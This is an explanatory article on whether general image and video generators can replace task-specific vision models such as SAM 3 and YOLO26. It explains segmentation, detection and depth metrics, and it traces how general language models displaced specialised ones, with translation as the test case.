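# Can one general-purpose vision model replace task-specific ones?

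## What vision models are asked to do and how they are scored

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are and how far away they are. Researchers have mostly built a separate model for each task. SAM 3, for example, outlines objects, and YOLO26 draws boxes around them. Language processing also used separate models for tasks such as translation and summarization, until large language models took over most of the work. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) predict that vision will follow, and that video generators will replace most task-specific models once the generators are cheap and reliable enough. Judging that prediction requires knowing what each model had to produce and how the experimenters scored its output.

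### One photograph, many outputs

*Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several tasks on one photograph of a street crossing with pedestrians, a road and vehicles. The same photograph can also illustrate the remaining tasks.

An object detector returns a rectangle around each pedestrian and vehicle, with a class name and a confidence score. A rectangle around a pedestrian also includes some of the road behind her. Segmentation is more exact because the model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to an object or class. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as person, road or vehicle, so two pedestrians who overlap in the picture merge into a single region. Instance segmentation gives each pedestrian a separate mask, which only makes sense for objects that can be counted. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues,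 2018) calls such objects "things" and shapeless regions like sky, grass and road "stuff". It proposes a combined task in which each pixel gets a class and, for things, a number identifying the individual object.

In referring segmentation, the user describes the target in words, such as "the woman on the pedestrian crossing", and the model returns a mask of only that target. In reasoning segmentation, the query leaves the target implicit. Shen and colleagues give the example of a kitchen and the question of what would be most dangerous for a child to touch. The model has to infer the answer, such as the stove, before it can outline it. The two tasks overlap. For example, the survey's reasoning query for the street photograph is mostly a long description of a pedestrian's hair, clothes and handbag.

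Depth estimation predicts a distance for every pixel. Metric depth is in metres. Relative depth is known only up to a scale and shift, so it can show that the woman is in front of a vehicle but not whether she is five metres away or ten. Surface normals describe which way each visible surface faces. Every pixel gets an arrow of length one, perpendicular to the surface, that points up from the road or horizontally out from the side of a bus.

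Testing any of this requires images with known answers, called ground truth. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) labelled 2.5 million objects in 328,000 everyday photographs. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes Cityscapes, a common benchmark of street scenes recorded from a car in 50 cities, most of them German. Its semantic test covers 19 classes. Finely labelling and checking one image took more than an hour and a half on average.

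### Scores for masks and boxes

Nearly all mask scores start from intersection over union (IoU). If P is the predicted mask and G the true one, then

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

that is, the pixels in both masks divided by the pixels in either. A perfect mask has an IoU of 1 and a mask that misses the object entirely has 0. The differences between published scores come from how researchers average it.

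For semantic segmentation the usual choice is mean IoU (mIoU). On Cityscapes, one pools the pixels of the whole test set, computes an IoU for each class and averages over the classes, so that a class with few pixels counts as much as the road. For referring and reasoning segmentation, where each query has its own target, two averages are in use:

gIoU = (1/N) Σ |Pᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

cIoU = Σ |Pᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σ |Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

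The first, generalized IoU (gIoU), averages the IoU over N queries. The second, cumulative IoU (cIoU), adds up all the intersections and all the unions before dividing. Suppose a model outlines a large object well, with 90 pixels in the intersection and 100 in the union, and a small object badly, with 1 pixel in the intersection and 10 in the union. Its gIoU is (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50, and its cIoU is 91/110, or about 0.83, because the small object has almost no weight in cIoU. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose targets include small parts such as a dog's ear, uses gIoU as its main score for this reason.

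The choice between gIoU and cIoU can reverse a ranking. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2 and a specialist segmentation system, Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok, on the reasoning benchmark ReasonSeg. GPT-Image-2 scored higher on gIoU (41.6 to 34.3) but lower on cIoU (42.8 to 43.4). (Papers usually print these scores as percentages.) Comparing one model's gIoU with another's cIoU therefore doesn't show which model is better.

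All versions of IoU are also lenient about the edges of large objects, because the many easy pixels inside outweigh errors along the outline. In an example from *Boundary IoU* (2021), a fridge scores 0.97 and a wing only 0.81 for this reason. Cordts and colleagues took the correct Cityscapes labels, shrank them eightfold, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a model had produced it. The blurred labels still reached an IoU of 90.7%. When pixels were weighted so that small pedestrians and vehicles counted as much as large ones, the score fell to 82.8%, which is the more relevant figure for driving.

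Detection and instance segmentation need a different score because the number of objects a model reports is not fixed in advance. Average precision (AP) ranks the model's detections from most to least confident. A detection is a hit if its IoU with a real object reaches a set threshold, but a second detection of the same object is an error. At each rank, precision is the share of detections so far that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages precision over the levels of recall. For example, if a street has two cars and a model reports one correct box for each car and one false box, AP is 1 when the false box has the lowest confidence. If the false box ranks between the two hits, precision is 1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so AP, in its simplest form, is about 0.83. Cityscapes averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and then over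 classes.

AP depends on confidence scores, so, as Kirillov and colleagues point out, it cannot be computed for outputs that lack them. This is a practical obstacle for image generators. A picture with every pedestrian painted a different colour may contain excellent masks, but it has no confidence values, so experimenters have to use another metric or add another model.

Human annotators would not score 100% on any of these measures, because they disagree too. Two Cityscapes annotators who labelled the same 30 images gave 96% of pixels the same class. Agreement on whole objects is lower. Kirillov and colleagues measured it with panoptic quality, which combines the overlap of matched segments with a penalty for missed and spurious ones. Doubly labelled Cityscapes images scored 69.7 out of 100. On another dataset, ADE20K, a single trained annotator relabelled 64 images after six months and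 scored 67.1 against the earlier labels. Kirillov and colleagues do not treat these figures as an upper bound for machines, but a lead of one or two points between models is small compared with this disagreement.

### Scores for depth and surface normals

Depth estimates are scored mainly with two metrics. Absolute relative error (AbsRel) is the average over pixels of |d − d*| / d*, where d is the predicted distance and d* the true distance; lower is better. δ1 is the share of pixels for which the larger of d/d* and d*/d is below 1.25; higher is better. In an example from *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026), the paper's model, Vision Banana, estimated the distance to a point in a holiday photograph as 13.71 metres, while the distance on Google Maps was 12.87 metres. The error of 0.84 metres gives an AbsRel of about 0.065 for that point. The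 estimate also passes the δ1 test, as would any between about 10.3 and 16.1 metres, so δ1 is a fairly loose standard.

Estimating depth from one photograph is harder than predicting masks in one respect, because the picture does not determine the scale. A furnished room and a dollhouse can produce the same image. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) measured how much this adds to the error in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*. When they replaced the average log depth of each prediction with the true average, their network's error fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of the error came from the overall scale.

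Many experiments therefore score relative depth. Before computing AbsRel, the experimenter scales and shifts each predicted depth map to fit the ground truth as closely as possible. A model that halves every distance has an AbsRel of 0.5 and a δ1 of zero when scored on metric depth, but a perfect score after this adjustment. Both kinds of result are called "AbsRel", and Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* that metrics with the same name can differ in this way. They also found that making a smooth surface bumpy barely changes any of the widely used depth scores, although people readily notice the bumps.

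Surface normals are simpler to score. The error at each pixel is the angle between the predicted and true arrows, and the score is the mean or median of these errors. Averaged over three indoor test sets, Vision Banana has a mean error of 15.5 degrees but a median of 9.3, which suggests that a minority of badly wrong pixels accounts for much of the mean.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

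Training sets a neural network's weights, the many adjustable values it contains. Pretraining is the first stage, which uses broad data before anyone has chosen a final task. Generative pretraining teaches a model to produce text, images or video, while non-generative pretraining teaches it useful image features without teaching it to generate images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, often after adding a task head, the final layers that turn features into boxes, masks or distances. This two-stage approach is not new. Eigen and colleagues pretrained part of their depth network to classify photographs, though the gain over starting from random weights was modest. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction with its correct answer, so that one set of weights can serve many tasks. Prompting means giving the model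 a written request, perhaps with an image attached, without changing its weights. Wiedemer and colleagues only prompted Veo 3, Google's video generator. Gabeur and colleagues created Vision Banana by instruction-tuning Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on a small share of vision examples mixed into its original training data.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Both papers call their results zero-shot but use the term differently. Wiedemer and colleagues mean prompt-only use, where an instruction replaces fine-tuning and task heads. Gabeur and colleagues mean zero-shot transfer, where a model is tested on a benchmark without having trained on that benchmark's training images, even if it learned the task from other data. Vision Banana learned depth estimation from computer-rendered scenes with known distances, so its depth scores count as zero-shot transfer but not as prompt-only use.

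Di and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that a model is given only a prompt, but they caution that a generator may have been trained on the task originally. They know this is true of Qwen-Edit-2511, an open image editor whose training data includes depth examples. It is also the most accurate generator in their depth test. Nobody outside the company can check this for a proprietary model.

Which comparison is fair depends on whether the models trained on the benchmark. On Cityscapes, Vision Banana has an mIoU of 69.9 and SAM 3 has 65.2, both without training on it. SegMan-L, which did train on it, scores 84.2. Vision Banana's score is good evidence that what the image generator learned carries over to unfamiliar data. SegMan-L's score is more relevant to someone who already has thousands of labelled street images from the right camera, since they could train a model on them.

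### What "replace" can mean

The simplest claim is that a general-purpose model is as accurate as task-specific ones when tested on the same images, with the same metric and the same access to training data. Wiedemer and colleagues do not claim this for Veo 3, which they found performed worse than task-specific models at edge detection and segmentation. Gabeur and colleagues claim it for Vision Banana, but only for zero-shot transfer.

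A buyer may care more about whether a general model is accurate enough for the job at an acceptable speed and cost. This can be easier than matching a specialist, since many uses do not need the best available mask, but it can also be much harder. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, Di and colleagues measured a relative-depth error of 8.9% for Qwen-Edit-2511 and 10.3% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. On the same type of graphics processor, the specialist processed 828 images a minute and Qwen-Edit-2511 processed 1.5. The camera used for Cityscapes recorded 17 frames a second, or 1,020 a minute. At 40 seconds per frame, Qwen-Edit-2511 is too slow to do this job in a moving car, even though it matches the specialist's accuracy.

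A general model can also skip detection and segmentation, which are often steps toward another answer, such as how many people are waiting at a crossing. A specialist counter locates each object and adds them up, whereas a multimodal language model, which takes in images and answers in text, gives the total directly. In the counting test by Di and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by 4.4 objects on average and the specialist CountGD++ by 16.7. Some uses still require the position of each object, such as a robot that has to pick one up.

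## Models built for one kind of task: SAM 3 and YOLO26

SAM 3's main job is outlining objects, but most of the model is general-purpose. It has about 850 million weights, according to *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). Roughly 750 million are in an image encoder and a text encoder, which were first trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs without any segmentation. The detector and tracker, which find objects and follow them, have only about 100 million. The specialisation comes from these two smaller parts and from the labels that Meta, its developer, collected to train the model.

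### From a phrase to masks

Meta's first Segment Anything Model (SAM, 2023) and SAM 2 (2024) returned the mask of one object that the user selected with a click or a box. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) notes that the original SAM could not work from a text description. SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a separate mask for every object that fits it. The user can also draw a box around one dog to get masks of all the dogs.

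The model first resizes the image to 1,008 × 1,008 pixels and divides it into 5,184 small patches. The image encoder turns each patch into a vector of features, and the text encoder does the same for the phrase. The fusion encoder then uses the phrase to update the image features. A patch's features now depend on the phrase, so a patch showing a bus window has different features for "bus" than for "window".

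The detector holds 200 learned vectors called object queries, each of which can detect one object. Over six layers, the queries exchange information with the image features and with one another, which helps prevent two queries from detecting the same object. Each layer scores how well each query's object fits the phrase and slightly corrects the query's box. A mask head then combines each query with the image features to produce that object's mask. A parallel output produces a single semantic mask for the phrase.

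One difficulty is that a query concentrates on a small region, while recognising an object often takes the whole scene. SAM 3 therefore has a separate presence token, a vector whose only job is to estimate whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture. The final score of query i is a product:

p(i fits the phrase) = p(i fits | phrase applies to the image) × p(phrase applies to the image)

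Suppose the phrase is "red apple" and the picture contains a red ball. A query might give the ball a score of 0.9, but if the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.09 and the user gets no mask. Training corrects the queries' match scores only on images where the phrase applies, so the queries can specialise in finding the object. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 detected objects on an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre processor.

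### Following objects through a video

In a video, the detector searches every frame for objects that fit the phrase. A tracker predicts where the objects from the previous frame have moved, using a memory of how each one looked earlier. The model then matches the detected masks to the predicted ones by their overlap and starts a new track for any detection without a match. Carion and colleagues kept the detector and tracker separate because their aims conflict. The detector should treat all dogs alike, for example, but the tracker has to tell them apart. They trained the tracker last, with the image encoder frozen.

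SAM 3 uses several fixed rules to clean up its tracks. It delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and drops a new track if the detector confirmed it in fewer than half of those frames. Another rule hides a track that later loses the detector's support. Hiding the track helps when only a person's hands have entered the picture and the detector cannot yet tell whether they belong to a man or a woman. The tracker also replaces its mask with a fresh one from the detector at regular intervals if both are confident, which keeps small errors from building up.

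Because SAM 3 tracks each object separately, the computation it needs grows with the number of objects. Tracking 64 objects at 30 frames a second took eight H200 processors. Meta's later update, *SAM 3.1*, tracks objects jointly through a shared memory and runs about seven times faster than SAM 3 with 128 objects on a single H100.

### Ambiguous clicks

Some requests have more than one right answer. A click on a bicycle's tyre can mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. If half of the training labels show the tyre and half show the whole bicycle, a network with a single output does best on average by giving the pixels of the bicycle's frame a probability of about one half, which is wrong under either reading.

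SAM 3's tracker, like the earlier SAM models, avoids this by predicting several masks for the same click. In training, only the mask with the lowest loss (the measure of error that training reduces) counts:

L = min(L₁, L₂, L₃)

If the label shows the whole bicycle, only the mask closest to that label improves, so one output can come to represent parts and another whole objects. The model also estimates the quality of each mask and returns the one with the highest estimate unless the user clicks again.

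Phrases can be ambiguous too. Carion and colleagues found that, without a remedy, SAM 3 tended to return masks for several valid but conflicting interpretations at once, and these masks sometimes overlapped. They added two competing sets of match scores, trained in the same winner-takes-all way, and a classifier that chooses between them. This reduced overlapping objects by 15%.

### How SAM 3 is scored

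Average precision depends on the order of a model's confidence scores, whatever their actual values. A model can therefore do well on it and still leave users guessing which confidence is high enough to trust. Carion and colleagues instead discard all predictions with a confidence of 0.5 or less and score the rest with classification-gated F1 (cgF1):

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The first factor, positive micro F1 (pmF1), measures how well the model finds and outlines objects, using only images that contain the requested object. It combines precision and recall, so both missed and spurious objects lower it. The second factor, the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL_MCC), ignores the masks and measures whether the model correctly judged the object to be present or absent. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong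 ones, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. Suppose a test has 100 image–phrase pairs and the object is present in 20. If a model answers "present" for 18 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80, it is right 90% of the time. But its MCC is only 0.73, so its cgF1 can't exceed 73, however good its masks are.

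On SA-Co/Gold, a test set that three people labelled independently, SAM 3 has a pmF1 of 65.9% and an IL_MCC of 0.82. Their product, cgF1, is 54.0. Humans score 77.0%, 0.94 and 72.8 on the same metrics. SAM 3 therefore reaches about 86% of the human level on both pmF1 and IL_MCC, but only 74% on cgF1.

The best earlier system in the comparison, OWLv2, scored 24.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, scored 13.0. But Meta designed this test along with the training data, and SAM 3's lead is much smaller elsewhere. On COCO's everyday objects, its box AP is 56.4, against 56.0 for the earlier detector DINO-X. SAM 3's advantage is greatest with unusual phrases and with objects absent from the picture, both of which its training data emphasized.

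### Labels from people and language models

Meta collected these data, called SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts), in a loop. One AI model proposes noun phrases for an image, and another, usually the current version of SAM 3, proposes masks for each phrase. A first check accepts or rejects each mask. A second check finds any matching objects that still lack masks, and a person adds those masks by hand. The team then retrains SAM 3 on the results and repeats the process.

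At first, people did all the checking, for 4.3 million image–phrase pairs. The team used their decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, Meta's multimodal language model, to do both checks. The team then compared the model with a single person, counting the majority vote of several annotators as correct. The model judged 77.7% of masks correctly, compared with 75% for the person. It was slightly worse at checking for missing objects, at 81.1% compared with 81.8%. In a test on food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the checking models had trained on, the human time per pair fell from 90 seconds for fully manual labelling to 23 seconds.

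| Training set | Source of the labels | Images or videos | Distinct phrases | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Co/HQ | People and AI checkers | 5.2 million images | 4.0 million | 52.3 million |
| SA-Co/SYN | AI models only | 39.4 million images | 38.0 million | 1.4 billion |
| SA-Co/EXT | Existing datasets, with added negative phrases | 9.3 million images | 497,400 | 70.5 million |
| SA-Co/VIDEO | People checking AI proposals | 52,500 videos | 24,800 | 467,000 tracked objects |

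In SA-Co/HQ, 88.5% of the image–phrase pairs are negatives, meaning the object is not in the picture. Many are deliberately hard. For a photograph of a grey Siamese cat, the system might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it keeps the phrase only if the current SAM 3 wrongly produces a mask for it. In a smaller experiment, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised IL_MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and cgF1 from 28.3 to 43.0, but hardly changed the mask score.

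The labels account for much more of SAM 3's lead than its architecture does. A lighter version trained only on SA-Co/EXT reached a cgF1 of 23.7, about the same as OWLv2. Adding the other two image sets raised the score to 47.4. In a separate experiment, the presence token added 1.5 points and slightly lowered the mask score. These experiments used shorter training runs under differing conditions, so their gains can't be summed, but the gain from the added image sets is clearly larger.

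The Llama checkers were also better than SAM 3 at recognising what is in a picture. Carion and colleagues still used SAM 3 to outline objects, but replaced its presence score, which estimates whether the object is in the picture, with one from the language model that checks for missing objects. This raised cgF1 from 54.0 to 61.2. Using the other checker to remove bad masks raised it to 62.3. Together, the two changes closed almost half of the gap to human performance.

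### One-pass detection in YOLO26

YOLO26 is much smaller than SAM 3 and, in its standard form, finds only the classes on a fixed list. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors in five sizes, from 2.4 to 55.7 million weights. The largest was trained on COCO images and has a box AP of 57.5 on COCO. SAM 3 comes within about a point of that in zero-shot transfer and accepts phrases far beyond COCO's classes, but it has 15 times as many weights as the largest YOLO26.

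Early neural detectors first proposed regions that might contain an object and then classified each one. YOLO ("you only look once") models locate and classify objects in one pass. YOLO26 resizes the image to 640 × 640 pixels and lays three grids over it, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The grids have 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells in total, and for each cell the network predicts one box, along with a score for every class.

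Many neighbouring positions will produce boxes for the same car, and AP counts each extra box as an error. Most detectors of this type therefore finish with non-maximum suppression, a filter that keeps the most confident box, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The filter adds a processing step, and it can delete a correct box when one pedestrian stands close behind another.

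YOLO26 can do without the filter because it has two detection heads on the same features. In training, the first head learns to predict each object from up to ten positions, which provides plenty of examples but leads to duplicates. The second learns to predict each object from exactly one position, so its output, at most 300 boxes, needs no filtering. The total loss is

L = α·L_many + (1 − α)·L_one

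where α falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.1. Early in training, the first head's many examples shape the shared features. Later the emphasis moves to the second head, which is the default in use. In a test on an intermediate version, this schedule gave an AP of 46.7, against 46.4 with equal weights throughout.

Omitting the filter lowers mean AP on COCO by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Across the five model sizes, scores range from 40.9 to 57.5 with the filter and from 40.1 to 56.9 without it. Processing an image takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre chip. The paper's abstract lists these times with the higher scores, but the documentation from Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, lists them with the filter-free scores.

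Other design choices correct specific failures. An object less than 8 pixels wide can fall between the centres of the grid cells, and then the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 treats such an object as 16 pixels wide when it assigns positions, but still trains on the true box. In the test of this change, AP on small objects rose from 29.0 to 29.6. Earlier YOLO versions also could not predict boxes wider than about 960 pixels. Removing the component responsible raised AP on large objects in high-resolution images by 2.2 points.

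### A head for each task

For other tasks, YOLO26 keeps the main network and changes the head and the loss. The segmentation head does not draw each mask from scratch. It predicts a set of shared maps P₁, P₂, … once per image, and for each object i a short list of coefficients c:

maskᵢ = cᵢ₁P₁ + cᵢ₂P₂ + …

An extra object thus costs only a few more numbers.

The pose head locates a person's joints. A hidden wrist is hard to place, and a plain loss would penalise the network heavily for an error it could hardly avoid. YOLO26 therefore also predicts its uncertainty about each joint, and the loss divides the error by this uncertainty. A separate penalty on high uncertainty prevents the network from marking every joint as uncertain. With the best weighting of the old and new losses, AP rose from 61.5 to 63.0.

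Objects in aerial photographs need rotated boxes. A tiny rotation could swap a box's width and height under the older convention for measuring its angle, so two almost identical boxes could have very different values. Measuring the angle from the long side raised AP from 47.7 to 49.0, and an additional loss for nearly square objects raised it to 50.2.

Each of these refinements adds only a point or two. The more basic benefit of a head is that it outputs coordinates, angles and confidence scores directly. An image generator outputs a picture, so it needs a readout, a fixed procedure that converts the picture's colours into such values.

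YOLO26 has separate weights for detection, segmentation, pose and rotated boxes, so a user who wants two of these has to run two models. Jocher and colleagues call the family "unified" in reference to its shared design and software. Training tasks together can reduce accuracy. YOLOE-26, a variant that accepts text prompts, reached a box AP of 28.5 when the researchers trained detection alone first and added the segmentation head later, compared with 27.8 when they trained both together.

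### Camera data and losses for depth

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Depth Anything 3* that a depth model needs no special architecture for its main network. They use a standard transformer, the type of network also used in language models, pretrained on ordinary images. The inputs, outputs and losses are specialised for depth.

Depth Anything 3 accepts one or more photographs, with or without camera data. If the user provides the camera's position, direction and field of view, a small network turns them into an extra input vector for each image. Otherwise the model uses a learned placeholder. Camera data are useful because two views from known positions determine distance by triangulation, which is impossible with a single photograph.

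For every pixel, the model predicts a depth D and a ray, which consists of the camera's position t and a direction d. The corresponding point in space is

P = t + D·d

so the pixels of several photographs combine into one three-dimensional scene. The training loss checks the depth, the ray and the resulting point. A further term compares the change in depth between neighbouring pixels with the true change. Suppose two neighbouring points on a wall are both 5 metres away and the model predicts 4.95 and 5.05. Each error is only 1%, but the model has put a 10-centimetre step in a flat wall, and this term penalises the step, which the usual depth scores barely register.

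The labels also needed special treatment because depth sensors leave gaps and make errors. The team trained a "teacher" model on computer-rendered scenes, where every distance is known, and used it to estimate complete depth maps for real photographs. They then scaled and shifted these maps to fit the sensor readings, so the final model learns fine detail from the teacher and overall geometry from the measurements.

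### Specialised models are becoming broader

SAM 3 handles detection, segmentation, tracking and counting with one set of weights, but all four tasks amount to finding objects. It cannot estimate depth, and its prompts are limited to a noun with one or two attributes. For longer requests, Carion and colleagues had a multimodal language model break the request into short phrases, send them to SAM 3 and inspect the masks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the combination scored 77.0 gIoU on the validation set of the reasoning benchmark ReasonSeg, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier system.

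SAM 3 also struggles with specialist vocabulary, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and with unusual images such as thermal photographs. On RF100-VL, a collection of specialised detection datasets, its AP rose from 15.2 without further training to 36.5 after ten-shot fine-tuning, which uses only a handful of labelled examples. AI can also make the new labels. The researchers excluded food and drink from SAM 3's training, then added labels for that subject made entirely by AI, and the results eventually caught up with those from human-corrected labels.

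YOLO26 has gained tasks since its release in January 2026. The June paper covers detection, instance segmentation, classification, pose and rotated boxes. Ultralytics' *YOLO11 vs YOLO26* adds semantic segmentation and depth estimation. A successor, YOLO27, was an unreleased preview in August 2026.

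## How general language models replaced task-specific ones

The prediction that image and video generators will replace models like SAM 3 and YOLO26 is based largely on what happened in language processing after about 2018, when general models replaced many task-specific ones. Prompting was only one step in that change. Not all specialised language models disappeared, and some of the old tasks fell out of use.

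### From task heads to a shared format

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually built a separate system for each language task. A translation system learned from sentences paired with their translations, a sentiment classifier learned from reviews labelled positive or negative, and neither benefited from the other's training. Many systems also worked in stages. A question-answering program might tag each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, parse the sentence's grammar, and then search for an answer.

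Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave task-specific language systems a common starting point, a network called BERT. They hid some words in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to fill the gaps using the words on both sides. For each task, they then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, which took a few hours at most on one graphics processor. BERT set records on eleven tasks. But users still needed a separate copy of the weights for each task, and BERT could not write a summary or a translation because it had only learned to fill gaps.

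*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) used one set of weights for ten tasks, with no separate output layers. It rewrote every task as question answering, so that each example had a context, a question and an answer. For a film review, the question was whether the review was positive or negative, and for an English sentence, it was what the German translation would be.

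Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) extended this idea in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which introduced the model T5. Each input began with a few words naming the task, and each output was text, even when the answer was a number. For a task that involved rating the similarity of two sentences on a scale up to 5, the researchers rounded the training scores to the nearest 0.2, and T5 answered with a string such as "2.6". The largest T5 had 11 billion weights and led on 18 of 24 tests, though on none of the translation tests. Although the tasks shared a format, the best results still came from fine-tuning the model separately on individual tasks, which produced different weights for each.

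### From prompts to instructions

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word on web pages, then tested it without fine-tuning on tasks that such pages happen to contain. When they added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary. The summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article, but they were clearly worse without "TL;DR:", so GPT-2 had learned something about what the abbreviation means.

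GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and left its weights unchanged. The table below compares some of their results with those of the best fine-tuned models of the time. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

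| Test | What it measures | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions, % correct | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks, average | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, % correct | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| DROP | Reading passages and calculating from them, F1 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
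| French to English | Translation, BLEU | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | Translation, BLEU | 32.6 | 45.6 |

GPT-3 was strong at recalling facts and writing English, which made up most of its training data, but it did no better than guessing on WiC. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, about three points below GPT-3, with roughly one five-hundredth of the weights. Few people would have given up their specialised models on these figures alone.

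Further training made general models much easier to use. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 datasets as written instructions with correct answers and fine-tuned a 137-billion-weight model, called FLAN, on them. They grouped the datasets by type of task and left the whole group out of fine-tuning before testing on any dataset in it, so a model tested on reading comprehension had never been fine-tuned on a reading-comprehension dataset. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both received only an instruction. This was a harder test than Vision Banana's zero-shot transfer, which left the benchmark's images out of training but not the task.

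*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on requests that people had sent to its models. Contractors wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to others, and OpenAI trained the model toward the answers that people preferred. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

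About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question answering that dominated research benchmarks. General models spread partly because people wanted help with tasks that had no specialised model.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Translation is a good test of how completely general language models replaced task-specific ones, because it had its own research field and commercial products, and its annual competition, WMT, uses human judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 60 systems in the 2025 round. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

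Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that the organisers only prompted, won in 14 language pairs. Nearly all the competing teams also started from a general language model, and only two entries were networks trained from scratch for translation. But teams trained the base model further for 23 entries and used prompting alone for eight. The extra training could help, as it did for Algharb, a translation model built from the 14-billion-weight Qwen 3, which ranked first from English into Chinese.

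The same competition shows why automatic scores should be treated with caution. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised model with 7 billion weights, came first in all but one language pair when software did the scoring, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

*In the Blind* (2026) had a similar problem. It collected translations from seven families of models and used automatic metrics to choose one for each document. When the chosen translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human annotators scored it within about 2 points of the six strongest WMT26 systems. When it came from an open model, usually one specialised in translation, it scored 14 to 17 points below the same six systems on the same passages. The specialised models were small, and the gap probably also exaggerates their weakness, because choosing by metric favours translations that the metrics overrate.

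The six strongest systems included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro themselves. Another, the University of Amsterdam's UvA-MT, prompts a language model for a translation, asks for a better one, and has a model compare candidate translations in pairs (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Human translators working from scratch still scored higher than any system.

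Tencent's Hunyuan team makes the case for specialised models in *Hy-MT3* (2026). Its main translation model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each word. The team compared it with general models, run either normally or with reasoning, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Two different methods of scoring by language model gave these averages over four benchmarks:

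| Model | Type | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Specialised in translation | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General, no reasoning | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | General, no reasoning | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General, with reasoning | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General, with reasoning | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation service | 71.1 | 69.9 |

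The specialised model scores about as well as much larger general models that answer directly, but below those that reason first. The size of that gap depends on the scoring method. The model trails GPT-6.1-Sol by 3.6 points on TransRubric, which Tencent developed, and by 1.1 on GEMBA. The translation service scores far lower on both.

Cohere, another AI company, allows a closer comparison because it built its translation model and its general model, Command A+, on the same foundation. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 83.6 for the translation model and 76.5 for Command A+ on the WMT26 texts, with a language model as judge. On an older test scored by xCOMET, a small network trained to imitate human ratings, Command A+ was slightly ahead, at 81.0 to 80.6. The measured benefit of specialising therefore depends heavily on the metric, and no human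 scores in the paper settle the question.

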